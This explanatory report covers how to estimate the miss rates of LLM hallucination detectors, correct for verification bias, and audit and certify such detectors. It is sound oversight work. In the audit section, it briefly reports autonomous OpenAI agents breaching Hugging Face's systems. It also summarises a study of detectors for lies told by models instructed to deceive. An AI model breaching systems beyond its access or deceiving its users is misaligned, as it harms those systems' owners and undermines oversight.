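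### Checking only the alarms

Staff often review flagged answers anyway, but those answers alone can't show how many hallucinations the detector misses. Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers in a month, 500 of them hallucinated, and the detector catches 300 of those and raises 475 false alarms. Reviewing all 775 alarms would show that 39% are correct, but would not uncover the 200 hallucinated answers among the 9,225 unflagged ones. The review would give the same result if the detector had missed 20 hallucinated answers or 2,000, although its sensitivity would be 94% in the first case and 13% in the second.

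Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when a patient's result on the test under study affects whether the patient gets the definitive test, such as a biopsy. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

The 39% is still a sound estimate. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the estimated share of positive results that are correct is unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets checked. That condition fails if reviewers start with the alarms that users complained about.

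Evaluations of language models have the same gap. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. A detector scored 2,989 of the assistant's answers, and GPT-5 re-read only the flagged ones. GPT-5 confirmed between 36% and 57% of the flags, depending on the version of the assistant. The resulting hallucination rate counts all unflagged answers as sound, including any errors the detector missed.

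*K-FinHallu* (2026) reports a field test of a deployed financial chatbot in which human assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 answers for errors of any kind. Experts inspected 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. Applying that share to all 960 gives the published hallucination rate of 21.9%. This assumes that the inspected answers were typical of the flagged ones and that the 1,305 unflagged answers contained no hallucinations.

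### Adding a sample of unflagged answers

In the worked example, a random sample of 500 unflagged answers would contain about 11 hallucinated ones. Each sampled answer stands for 9,225/500 = 18.45 unflagged answers.

| | Answers | Reviewed | Found hallucinated | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 775 | 775 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Unflagged | 9,225 | 500 | 11 | 18.45 | 203 |

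Estimated sensitivity is 300/(300 + 203), or 60%. Leaving out the weights would give 300/311, or 96%.

In general, let F and U be the numbers of flagged and unflagged answers, and p and q the shares of reviewed answers in each group that are hallucinated. Then

sensitivity = F·p / (F·p + U·q).

Begg and Greenes proposed this correction for medical tests. It requires that, within each group, the choice of answers to review not depend on whether they are hallucinated. Sampling at random within each group ensures this.

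Even with 1,275 reviews, the sensitivity estimate is imprecise. The exact 95% interval for 11 misses in 500 unflagged answers is 1.1% to 3.9%, or about 102 to 360 misses among all unflagged answers, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 45% to 75%. Reviewing 2,000 unflagged answers would narrow the sensitivity interval to about 53% to 68%.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the misses, so reviewing every alarm is a poor use of labels. With the same 1,275 labels, the operator could review a random 300 alarms and 975 unflagged answers, which would shrink the interval to roughly 49% to 71%.

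### When the sample contains few misses

In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) show how unstable the correction becomes when reviewers find only a few misses. In their hypothetical screening programme, 40 of 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy. Corrected sensitivity is 57% if five of those 40 have cancer, 77% if two do, 87% if one does, and 100% if none do.

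A study of cervical cancer screening reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no missed cases. Cronin and Vickers calculate that one missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%.

They also simulated a screening study with 5,000 people and a true AUROC of 0.75. When 10% of the people had the definitive test, mostly those with high scores, 95% of the corrected AUROCs fell between 0.58 and 0.86. That is about as imprecise as a study of 100 people who all have the definitive test.

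An operator who finds no misses should therefore report an upper limit on the miss rate instead of 100% sensitivity. If a check of 500 unflagged answers finds no misses, the miss rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence. In the example, that rate would mean 55 misses, and sensitivity could be as low as 84%.

*HalluPeer* (2026) tested text-based detectors on manually annotated peer reviews from real use. A fine-tuned model caught all 20 hallucinations but raised false alarms on 22.1% of sound cases. Because the sample of hallucinations is so small, the model's true sensitivity could be as low as 83%. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of the 20 and raised false alarms on 0.3% of sound cases. A difference of three hallucinations is too small to establish which model catches more.

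### A study that checked both groups

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, reviewed both flagged and accepted claims. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions written for the study, and GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against passages from European guidelines. The same sampling plan would work for a single-pass detector, although this verifier isn't one because it reads text.

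Masimov and colleagues audited all 606 flags. Between 45% and 51% were true hallucinations (claims that contradicted the guidelines), depending on how the system retrieved passages.

For the accepted claims, a second judge model re-examined 300 and disputed 11. A doctor then reviewed all 11, plus a random 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the disputed claims and two of the others were wrong. The weighted miss rate is

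(289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11) = 3.2%,

with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. Ignoring the weights would give 5%. (The paper describes the unweighted figure as roughly three times too high, but its own numbers give a factor of 1.6.) The disputed claims were wrong 12 times as often as the others, yet about two thirds of the estimated errors lie among the undisputed claims because there are so many more of them.

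An error rate of 3.2% across all 14,274 accepted claims would mean the verifier missed about 452 errors, compared with the 284 hallucinations it correctly flagged. If both counts cover the same set of answers, its sensitivity was about 39%, though the interval for the miss rate is consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from 23% to 75%. The published recall figures are harder to interpret because they count only errors that the system flagged at least once. The headline result, that 1.7% of final answers contained genuine errors, also excludes errors in claims the verifier accepted.

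Even the 39% mixes two standards, since flagged claims had to contradict the guidelines, while the doctor judged accepted claims by clinical correctness. Medical researchers call this differential verification. An operator can avoid it by mixing flagged and unflagged answers in one queue, hiding the scores, and giving reviewers the same instructions for every answer.

### Prediction-powered inference

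An operator can stretch a small set of human labels by combining it with automatic labels for the rest of the traffic. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to do this without assuming that the automatic labels are accurate. The basic estimate of the hallucination rate is

average automatic label on the unreviewed answers + average of (human label − automatic label) on the reviewed ones.

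Suppose a judge model marks 6.4% of the unreviewed answers as hallucinated. People review 500 random answers and mark 5.0% as hallucinated, while the judge marks 6.8% of the same 500. The judge is 1.8 percentage points too high on the reviewed answers, so the corrected estimate of the hallucination rate is 6.4% − 1.8% = 4.6%. This correction removes the judge's bias on average, however large it is.

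The gain in precision depends on how closely the automatic labels follow the human ones. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compares translation systems and derives the share of human labels saved, which is approximately the squared correlation between automatic and human labels when there are many more automatic ones.

In the example with 10,000 answers, the detector's alarms have a correlation of 0.45 with the truth and would save about 20% of the labels needed to estimate the hallucination rate. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 has a correlation of 0.78 and would save about 61%.

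These savings require multiplying every automatic label in the formula by a weight, λ. Poor predictions can make the basic method less precise than human labels alone, so *PPI++* (2023) introduced a way to choose λ from the data. Using the detector's alarms at full weight would require about 40% more human labels than ignoring them, and the best weight is about 0.37.

To estimate sensitivity, an operator can apply the method to the unflagged answers alone. Hallucinations are rarer there, so if the judge's error rates stay the same, its correlation with the truth drops to 0.66 and it saves about 44% of the labels. A judge that misses the same hallucinations as the detector would save almost no labels.

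The reviewed answers must also come from the same traffic as the unreviewed ones, and the judge must not have been tuned on the reviewed answers. Last month's human labels can't correct this month's automatic ones if the judge's errors have changed. The usual confidence intervals assume that the estimate is roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful when a sample contains only 11 misses.

### What drift alarms can reveal

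A drift alarm compares recent inputs, hidden states or scores with older ones and signals when they differ. It runs continuously and needs no new labels. However, *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that an unlabelled check can detect only changes that affect the inputs. A drift alarm would not have warned the tax service in country B, where the law changed but the questions and answers did not.

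Drift alarms are more useful for catching threshold problems after a model update. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds so that probes for harmful prompts flagged 1% of benign prompts, then updated the models without changing the probes or thresholds. Across 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and at least halved in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

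If the scores are normally distributed, an upward shift of about 1.3 standard deviations would be enough to cause that rise. AUROC would stay the same if the scores of harmful prompts shifted by the same amount.

Shire and Kim compared three checks on the first group of updates, across many layers. The first re-scored stored benign prompts with the new model and estimated the false-alarm rate from the mean and spread of the scores. It detected 92% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 90% of the rest. A check based on AUROC detected only 2%. A general test for any difference in the score distribution detected more than 92% but cleared only 54% of the harmless cases, so staff using it would often investigate harmless changes.

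Resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons in that group. Measuring how many harmful prompts the probe still catches requires labelled harmful prompts as well.

The method is harder to use for hallucinations because a new model writes new answers that nobody has labelled, whereas a benign prompt stays benign when the model changes. The operator could feed the old sound answers through the new model, but the new model didn't write them, so their scores may differ from those of its own sound answers.

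### When to measure again

Some changes are likely enough to affect a detector that an operator should repeat the measurement without waiting for a drift alarm.

| Event | Reason to measure again |
|---|---|
| Model update | Hidden states, the hallucination rate and the kinds of error can all change |
| New system prompt | It alters the hidden states of every later token, and often the length and style of answers |
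| New retrieval source | The same claim can gain or lose support, and the model reads different text |
| New user group | Users may ask about topics on which the model errs more often or in other ways |
| Change in facts or rules | A true answer can become false with no change in the traffic |

Model updates can change the base rate of hallucination. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 22.0% of o3's responses contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking. A drop that large would greatly lower the share of a detector's alarms that are correct.

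Masimov and colleagues found that 37 of the 606 flags concerned claims that matched a different edition of a guideline from the one in the system's retrieval collection. Replacing an edition would therefore change which answers count as hallucinated, even if the model's wording stayed the same.

User groups matter because hallucination rates differ between topics. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) reports human labels for 800 question-answer pairs from real conversations with 25 language models. Hallucinations appeared in 31.4% of the pairs overall and in 60% of those about mathematics and number problems.

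A change in facts may not appear in any of the operator's records. Labelling a small random sample every month guards against missing such a change, and the operator can pool the monthly results into a more precise estimate for as long as nothing changes.

### Answers nobody can check

Reviewers can't judge some answers because they depend on a user's private circumstances or on sources the reviewers can't obtain. Even a few such answers can change the sensitivity estimate substantially. With 25 undecidable answers among the 500 unflagged ones in the example, sensitivity would be 60% if none of the 25 were hallucinated and 31% if all of them were. Reporting both figures is safer than dropping the undecidable answers, which assumes that they are hallucinated as often as the rest. That assumption is doubtful because obscure claims are harder to check and easier to get wrong.

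*Anticipating missing reference standard data when planning diagnostic accuracy studies* (Naaktgeboren, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) advises medical researchers on how to plan for missing results. An operator could likewise decide in advance which second source or specialist will handle the answers that the first reviewer cannot settle.

### Privacy

Random sampling requires people to read conversations that the detector did not flag. The financial chatbot's operator allowed publication of aggregate figures only, so outsiders cannot re-check the labels. Gao recommends access controls and minimal retention for monitoring logs. An operator could keep the score and the verdict and delete the text, but would then have no stored answers to re-score after a model update. If users can opt out, the estimate covers only those who stayed in.

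### When alarms change the answers

Once a detector's alarms affect what users see, the traffic no longer shows how well the detector performs. If the system withholds flagged answers, users can complain only about unflagged ones, and some will create new traffic by rephrasing their questions. The operator therefore needs to save the original answer and its score before the system intervenes, and have reviewers label that answer.

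The effect of acting on a detector's flags needs to be measured separately. In the cardiology study, the system rewrote flagged claims and checked them again. The verifier still flagged 49 genuine errors in the final answers, and the rewriting had introduced 17 of them. Some of these 17 had been correct claims that the verifier wrongly flagged.

### Rare severe errors

Random sampling is inefficient for errors that are rare but dangerous, such as a dose ten times too high. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged answers contains such an error, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 of those answers and find no such errors. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would have to check about 30,000.

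An operator can sample more heavily where severe errors are most likely or would do the most harm, for instance by checking every answer that states a dose, and then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Planting known errors in test answers can also reveal kinds of errors the detector misses, although it may respond differently to planted errors than to the model's own. User reports add real cases, but confirmed reports give only a lower limit on the number of misses.

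Collections of difficult cases are useful for comparing versions of a system, but not for estimating how often it fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety tests built from challenging production conversations and warns that their error rates do not represent average traffic.

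## What a third-party audit can certify

An operator that measures its own detector usually hopes for a good result, so customers and regulators may want an outside check. They can ask an auditor to certify the detector, which means stating with a given confidence that it meets an error limit in a named setting and period. An auditor can also attest to weaker claims, which are easier to check but easy to mistake for certification.

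### Four claims an auditor might attest

| Claim | Evidence | Access | Can an audit supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark result is reproducible | The same score from the same answers, labels and code | Test data, code, and the model or its stored hidden states | Yes |
| The test was sound | Relabelled answers, naive baselines and other controls | The same, plus new answers written by the monitored model | Mostly, since controls cover only the shortcuts someone thought of |
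| The detector meets an error limit in a named setting | Labels for a random sample of answers from that setting | Live answers and scores, with proof of the model and threshold behind them | Yes, for the period sampled |
| The detector will go on meeting the limit | Answers that do not exist yet | Continuing access | No, but the auditor can set an expiry date and test again |

Reproducing a result can settle disputes. For example, rerunning the PARALLAX probe on HaluEval would show which of its conflicting published AUROCs is right. But a reproducible result may still be uninformative. ReDeEP's score on RAGTruth is one example, because a rule that only recognizes the task scores nearly as high.

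Even a sound benchmark test measures a detector's performance only on the benchmark's answers. Auditors cannot use an AUROC from trivia questions to determine what fraction of hallucinations the detector would miss in a customer-service system with its own threshold. To measure that miss rate, they need labeled answers from that system.

An audit cannot establish how a detector will perform in the future, because that depends on later events. In the example of the two tax services, a certificate issued in country B the day before the reform would have been inaccurate the next day.

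### What independence can correct

An independent audit is a good remedy for selective reporting. Suppose a detector passes a test if it misses none of 59 hallucinated answers. A detector with a true miss rate of 5% will pass about one test in twenty by luck. If its vendor runs the test on 20 separate samples and publishes only the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 63%. An auditor can prevent this by fixing the sample size and the pass criterion in advance and reporting every attempt.

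Conflicts of interest are harder to remove, because the company under audit often pays the auditor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales and using the lowest of the three as the overall grade. One scale, principal independence, concerns who controls the auditor. Self-review gets 0, a second team in the same reporting line gets 1, and a separate firm paid by the company gets 2. A grade of 3 requires a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, to appoint and pay the auditor.

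Even an auditor with a grade of 3 can reach the wrong conclusion if its test data differ from real use in the same way as the developer's. Suppose a developer validates a probe on short trivia answers, and the auditor writes 5,000 new trivia questions and keeps them private. The probe may do equally well on both sets and still fail in a service that writes long reports, because neither set included long answers. Testing the probe on a sample of the service's own answers would fix this, whereas greater independence would not.

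### Judges that share the model's blind spots

Auditors may use a language model to label answers, because human labels are expensive. If that model belongs to the same family as the monitored model, it may label the monitored model's false claims as true. Ghanem and Al-Bander use the term "substrate independence" to describe how far the auditor's AI tools share models, training data, software or hosting with the audited system.

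Suppose the detector and the judge each miss a share p of hallucinated answers, and their misses have correlation ρ. By Ghanem and Al-Bander's formula, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ · p(1 − p).

The auditor sees only the hallucinations that the judge recognizes, which are a share 1 − p of the total. Among these, the detector misses

[p − p² − ρ · p(1 − p)] / (1 − p) = p(1 − ρ).

The measured miss rate is therefore the true rate multiplied by 1 − ρ, assuming the judge never marks a sound answer as hallucinated. The table shows the effect on a detector with a true miss rate of 10%. The last column gives its chance of passing the test, which requires no misses on 59 hallucinated answers.

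| Correlation of misses | Measured miss rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 0.44 | 5.6% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 1.0% | 55% |

The value 0.44 comes from an earlier experiment in which nine judge models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that it may not apply to audits, because those judges were rating generated text. The value 0.90 is close to the value they assume, but did not measure, for a judge from the same family. Their estimate that a typical internal audit finds 5.9% of the faults it could detect also rests on assumed values, and ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% under other assumptions they tried.

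A judge from another vendor should reduce the correlation but probably won't eliminate it. An auditor can measure the problem by having people check a random sample of answers against outside sources, including answers that both the judge and the detector accepted. Ghanem and Al-Bander cap the substrate grade at 1 if the company won't disclose its model family.

Their remaining scale, evidence independence, grades records by who could have altered them. An operator's own logs get a 1, since the operator could delete awkward cases. Signed logs with an outside witness get a 2, and records produced on hardware that proves which program ran can get a 3. Each record should also state which answers it covers and what it leaves out, because even an untampered log of English conversations, for example, is no evidence about German ones.

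A high grade describes only how independent the audit was. Ghanem and Al-Bander stress that it does not certify the audited system as safe or correct.

### Access to hidden states

An auditor can calculate error rates from answers, alarms and labels alone. But to confirm that the stated detector produced the alarms, the auditor has to rerun it. This requires the hidden states for each sampled answer, or a way to run the deployed model with the same prompt, retrieved documents and numerical precision. Rathmayr and colleagues found that even a copy of the right model can give the wrong result if it runs at a different precision.

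The auditor also needs proof that the audited version is the one deployed. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note that a company may run many variants of a model and may change system prompts, filters or retrieval sources without changing the model itself. They suggest using statistical signatures of a model's behaviour to match the audited model to the deployed one. If the detector is a probe, the auditor could also send the same prompts to both models and compare the detector's scores.

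Companies resist such access because it could expose trade secrets or user data. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors work on company premises or in secure computing environments. There, auditors could test the model without copying it, and the company couldn't watch the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for this purpose, but only on small systems that were not in production.

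Outside investigators may get much less access. After autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers conducted the only external investigation. The researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

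Goyal and colleagues also measured how much access helps an auditor who builds a detector from scratch. They trained small neural networks to recognize lies told by four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They counted a false answer as a lie if the model gave it when instructed to deceive but otherwise answered correctly, so the task differs from hallucination detection.

| Information available to the auditor | Labelled transcripts | Mean AUROC |
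|---|---|---|
| Text and token probabilities | 3,000 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 100 | 0.92 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 3,000 | 0.98 |

The layer nearest the output added 0.13 to AUROC on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. A company might therefore agree to share only that layer. That could be enough for an auditor who wants an independent second detector, but not for one who wants to rerun the PARALLAX probe, which needs four layers.

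With full access and the most training data, AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training but 0.67 on other kinds. When the auditor could see hidden layers, adding training data lowered AUROC on new kinds of lie by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. Even an auditor who can see every hidden state therefore still needs labelled examples from the setting the certificate covers.

### Assurance levels

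Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They designed the levels for audits of a whole company's safety and security practices. The last column below applies them to a claim about a detector.

| Level | Access and duration | Meant to detect | What it could support about a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Outputs and token scores, for weeks to a few months | Obvious failures in standard tests, large gaps between policy and documents | A recalculation from scores the company supplies |
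| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to internals, logs and staff, for months | Negligence, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice | A rerun of some tests and a check that the tested model is in service |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, for years | Most concealment, and changes that invalidate earlier findings | An error limit measured on live answers and renewed after changes |
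| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access with tamper-evident records and hardware checks | Deliberate deception by a well-funded company | The same claim, even if the operator tries to fake the evidence |

At AAL-1, the auditor does not get hidden states and so could not run a white-box detector independently. Brundage and colleagues mention access to internals for some tests at AAL-2, but promise full access only at AAL-3. An audit of one detector could combine features of different levels. For instance, an AAL-2 audit could certify an error limit if the operator also provided a random sample of live answers and their hidden states.

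Brundage and colleagues estimate, with much uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year, and neither was feasible when they wrote. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

A higher assurance level gives more protection against omissions and fraud, but it doesn't improve the choice of labels. If the auditor and operator agree to count unsupported statements when users care about false ones, even an AAL-4 audit would certify the wrong quantity.

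### The cost of labelling

To certify a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence, an auditor needs to test the detector on 59 hallucinated answers and find no misses. The sample-size calculation is the same as for false alarms. If 2% of answers are hallucinated, the auditor will have to label about 59/0.02 = 2,950 randomly chosen answers, on average, to find 59 hallucinated ones. To be 95% sure of finding that many, the auditor should plan to label about 3,600.

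At five minutes each, 2,950 labels would take 246 hours, which would cost little compared with the estimated price of an AAL-1 audit. But a test that allows no misses often fails a good detector. The next table shows larger tests that give the same guarantee while allowing a few misses. The last column shows the chance that a detector with a true miss rate of 1% passes.

| Misses allowed | Hallucinated answers needed | Random answers at a 2% base rate | Chance of passing |
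|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 2,950 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 4,650 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 6,200 | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 9,050 | 96% |

A miss rate can't be interpreted without a false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags every answer misses nothing. If scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 must flag about 37% of hallucination-free answers to catch 95% of hallucinated ones. If 2% of answers are hallucinated, only one alarm in twenty would be correct. Ghanem and Al-Bander do not allow auditors to report sensitivity or specificity alone.

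Labelling errors can also cause a good detector to fail the audit. If reviewers wrongly mark 1% of sound answers as hallucinated, they add about 29 false cases to a sample of 2,950, and this detector would appear to miss 18 of them. A second reviewer should therefore check every answer marked as hallucinated, without knowing whether the detector flagged it. Rechecking only the apparent misses would bias the result in the detector's favour.

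The sample supports a claim about the average user. To certify the same limit separately for five user groups, the auditor would need 59 hallucinated answers from each group. If 2% of the answers in every group are hallucinated, that would take about 14,750 labels in total.

### Arguments for and against audits

Unlike a published benchmark, a good auditor can use fresh private test sets, so that developers can't train on the questions, and state the criteria in advance, so that they can't choose a favourable threshold afterwards. The auditor can also put an expiry date on the findings so that customers know when the evidence is out of date. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold, because some findings may become misleading within days or weeks.

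A certificate can also do harm. Staff who see the word "certified" may stop checking unflagged answers, even in settings the auditor never tested. An operator could lower the detector's flagging threshold while the auditor collects answers, then raise it later to reduce review work. Developers who repeatedly submit detectors to the same private test can learn which changes raise their scores, even if they never see the questions. Auditors can counter these tactics by logging the threshold continuously and drawing new answers for each attempt, but both measures make the audit more expensive.

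Certification makes the most sense for systems that change slowly and whose errors are expensive. If an operator updates its model every month, repeating even the smallest test each time would take 35,400 labels a year. Such an operator would probably do better to label a small random sample continuously and pay an auditor to check the sampling and the labels.

### What current audit laws require

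Recent audit laws mostly regulate AI developers or auditors, and none of those discussed below appears to set an error limit for hallucination detectors. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, comes closest to a general audit duty. It requires large frontier developers to commission an annual independent audit from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). This applies to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

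The Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which concerns catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. False tax advice would not normally count as such a risk. The audit would cover a hallucination detector only if the developer's published safety framework relied on one to control a catastrophic risk. Even then, as the law firm Akerman explains, auditors check whether developers follow their stated protocols, and the state does not judge which outputs are good or bad.

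From January 2029, California's AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to audit the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not audit their own work, but they may accept reasonable payment from the company under audit. Their reports must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. If such an audit covered a white-box detector, an auditor who never received the hidden states would therefore have to disclose that. The law sets no performance standard for detectors.

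A companion law, SB 813, creates a voluntary framework for organizations that assess AI systems, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. MLex (2026) quotes a policy analyst who expects both California laws to lead to further audit requirements.

Other laws could serve as models for a rule about detectors. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. The EU AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, but Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that these logs need not be tamper-evident, which would make them less useful for auditing a detector.

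### A model certificate

The example below uses an invented detector at country A's tax service. The auditor set the sample size and pass criterion before seeing any answers.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setting | English-language tax questions from the public in country A, answered in January 2027 |
| Model version | Weights, 4-bit precision, system prompt and document collection identified by digital fingerprints, and matched to the live service each day |
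| Detector and threshold | Logistic probe, version 3, layer 18; alarm above 0.31 |
| Label criterion | Hallucinated if any claim is false under the law in force on the day of the answer |
| Labelling | Two tax advisers who could not see the scores; a third settled disagreements |
| Sample | Random answers until the 181st hallucinated one, 9,050 in total; users who opted out of review excluded |
| Miss rate | Below 5% at 95% confidence (3 of 181 missed, 4 allowed) |
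| False-alarm rate | Below 36% at 95% confidence (3,104 of 8,869 sound answers flagged) |
| Correct alarms | 178 of 3,282, or 5% |
| Independence | Auditor paid by the operator (2), human labels (3), signed logs with an outside witness (2); overall grade 2 |
| Not covered | Other languages, individual user groups, severity of errors, users who opted out |
| Expiry | April 30, 2027, or immediately if the model, prompt, documents, threshold or relevant tax law changes |

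The certificate leaves out AUROC because the operator uses only one threshold. It also shows that achieving the low miss rate would require staff to review more than a third of all answers, and that they would find an error in about one of every 18 they checked. The service in country B could not rely on this certificate, even with the same model, detector and questions, and would need its own labels under its own law.
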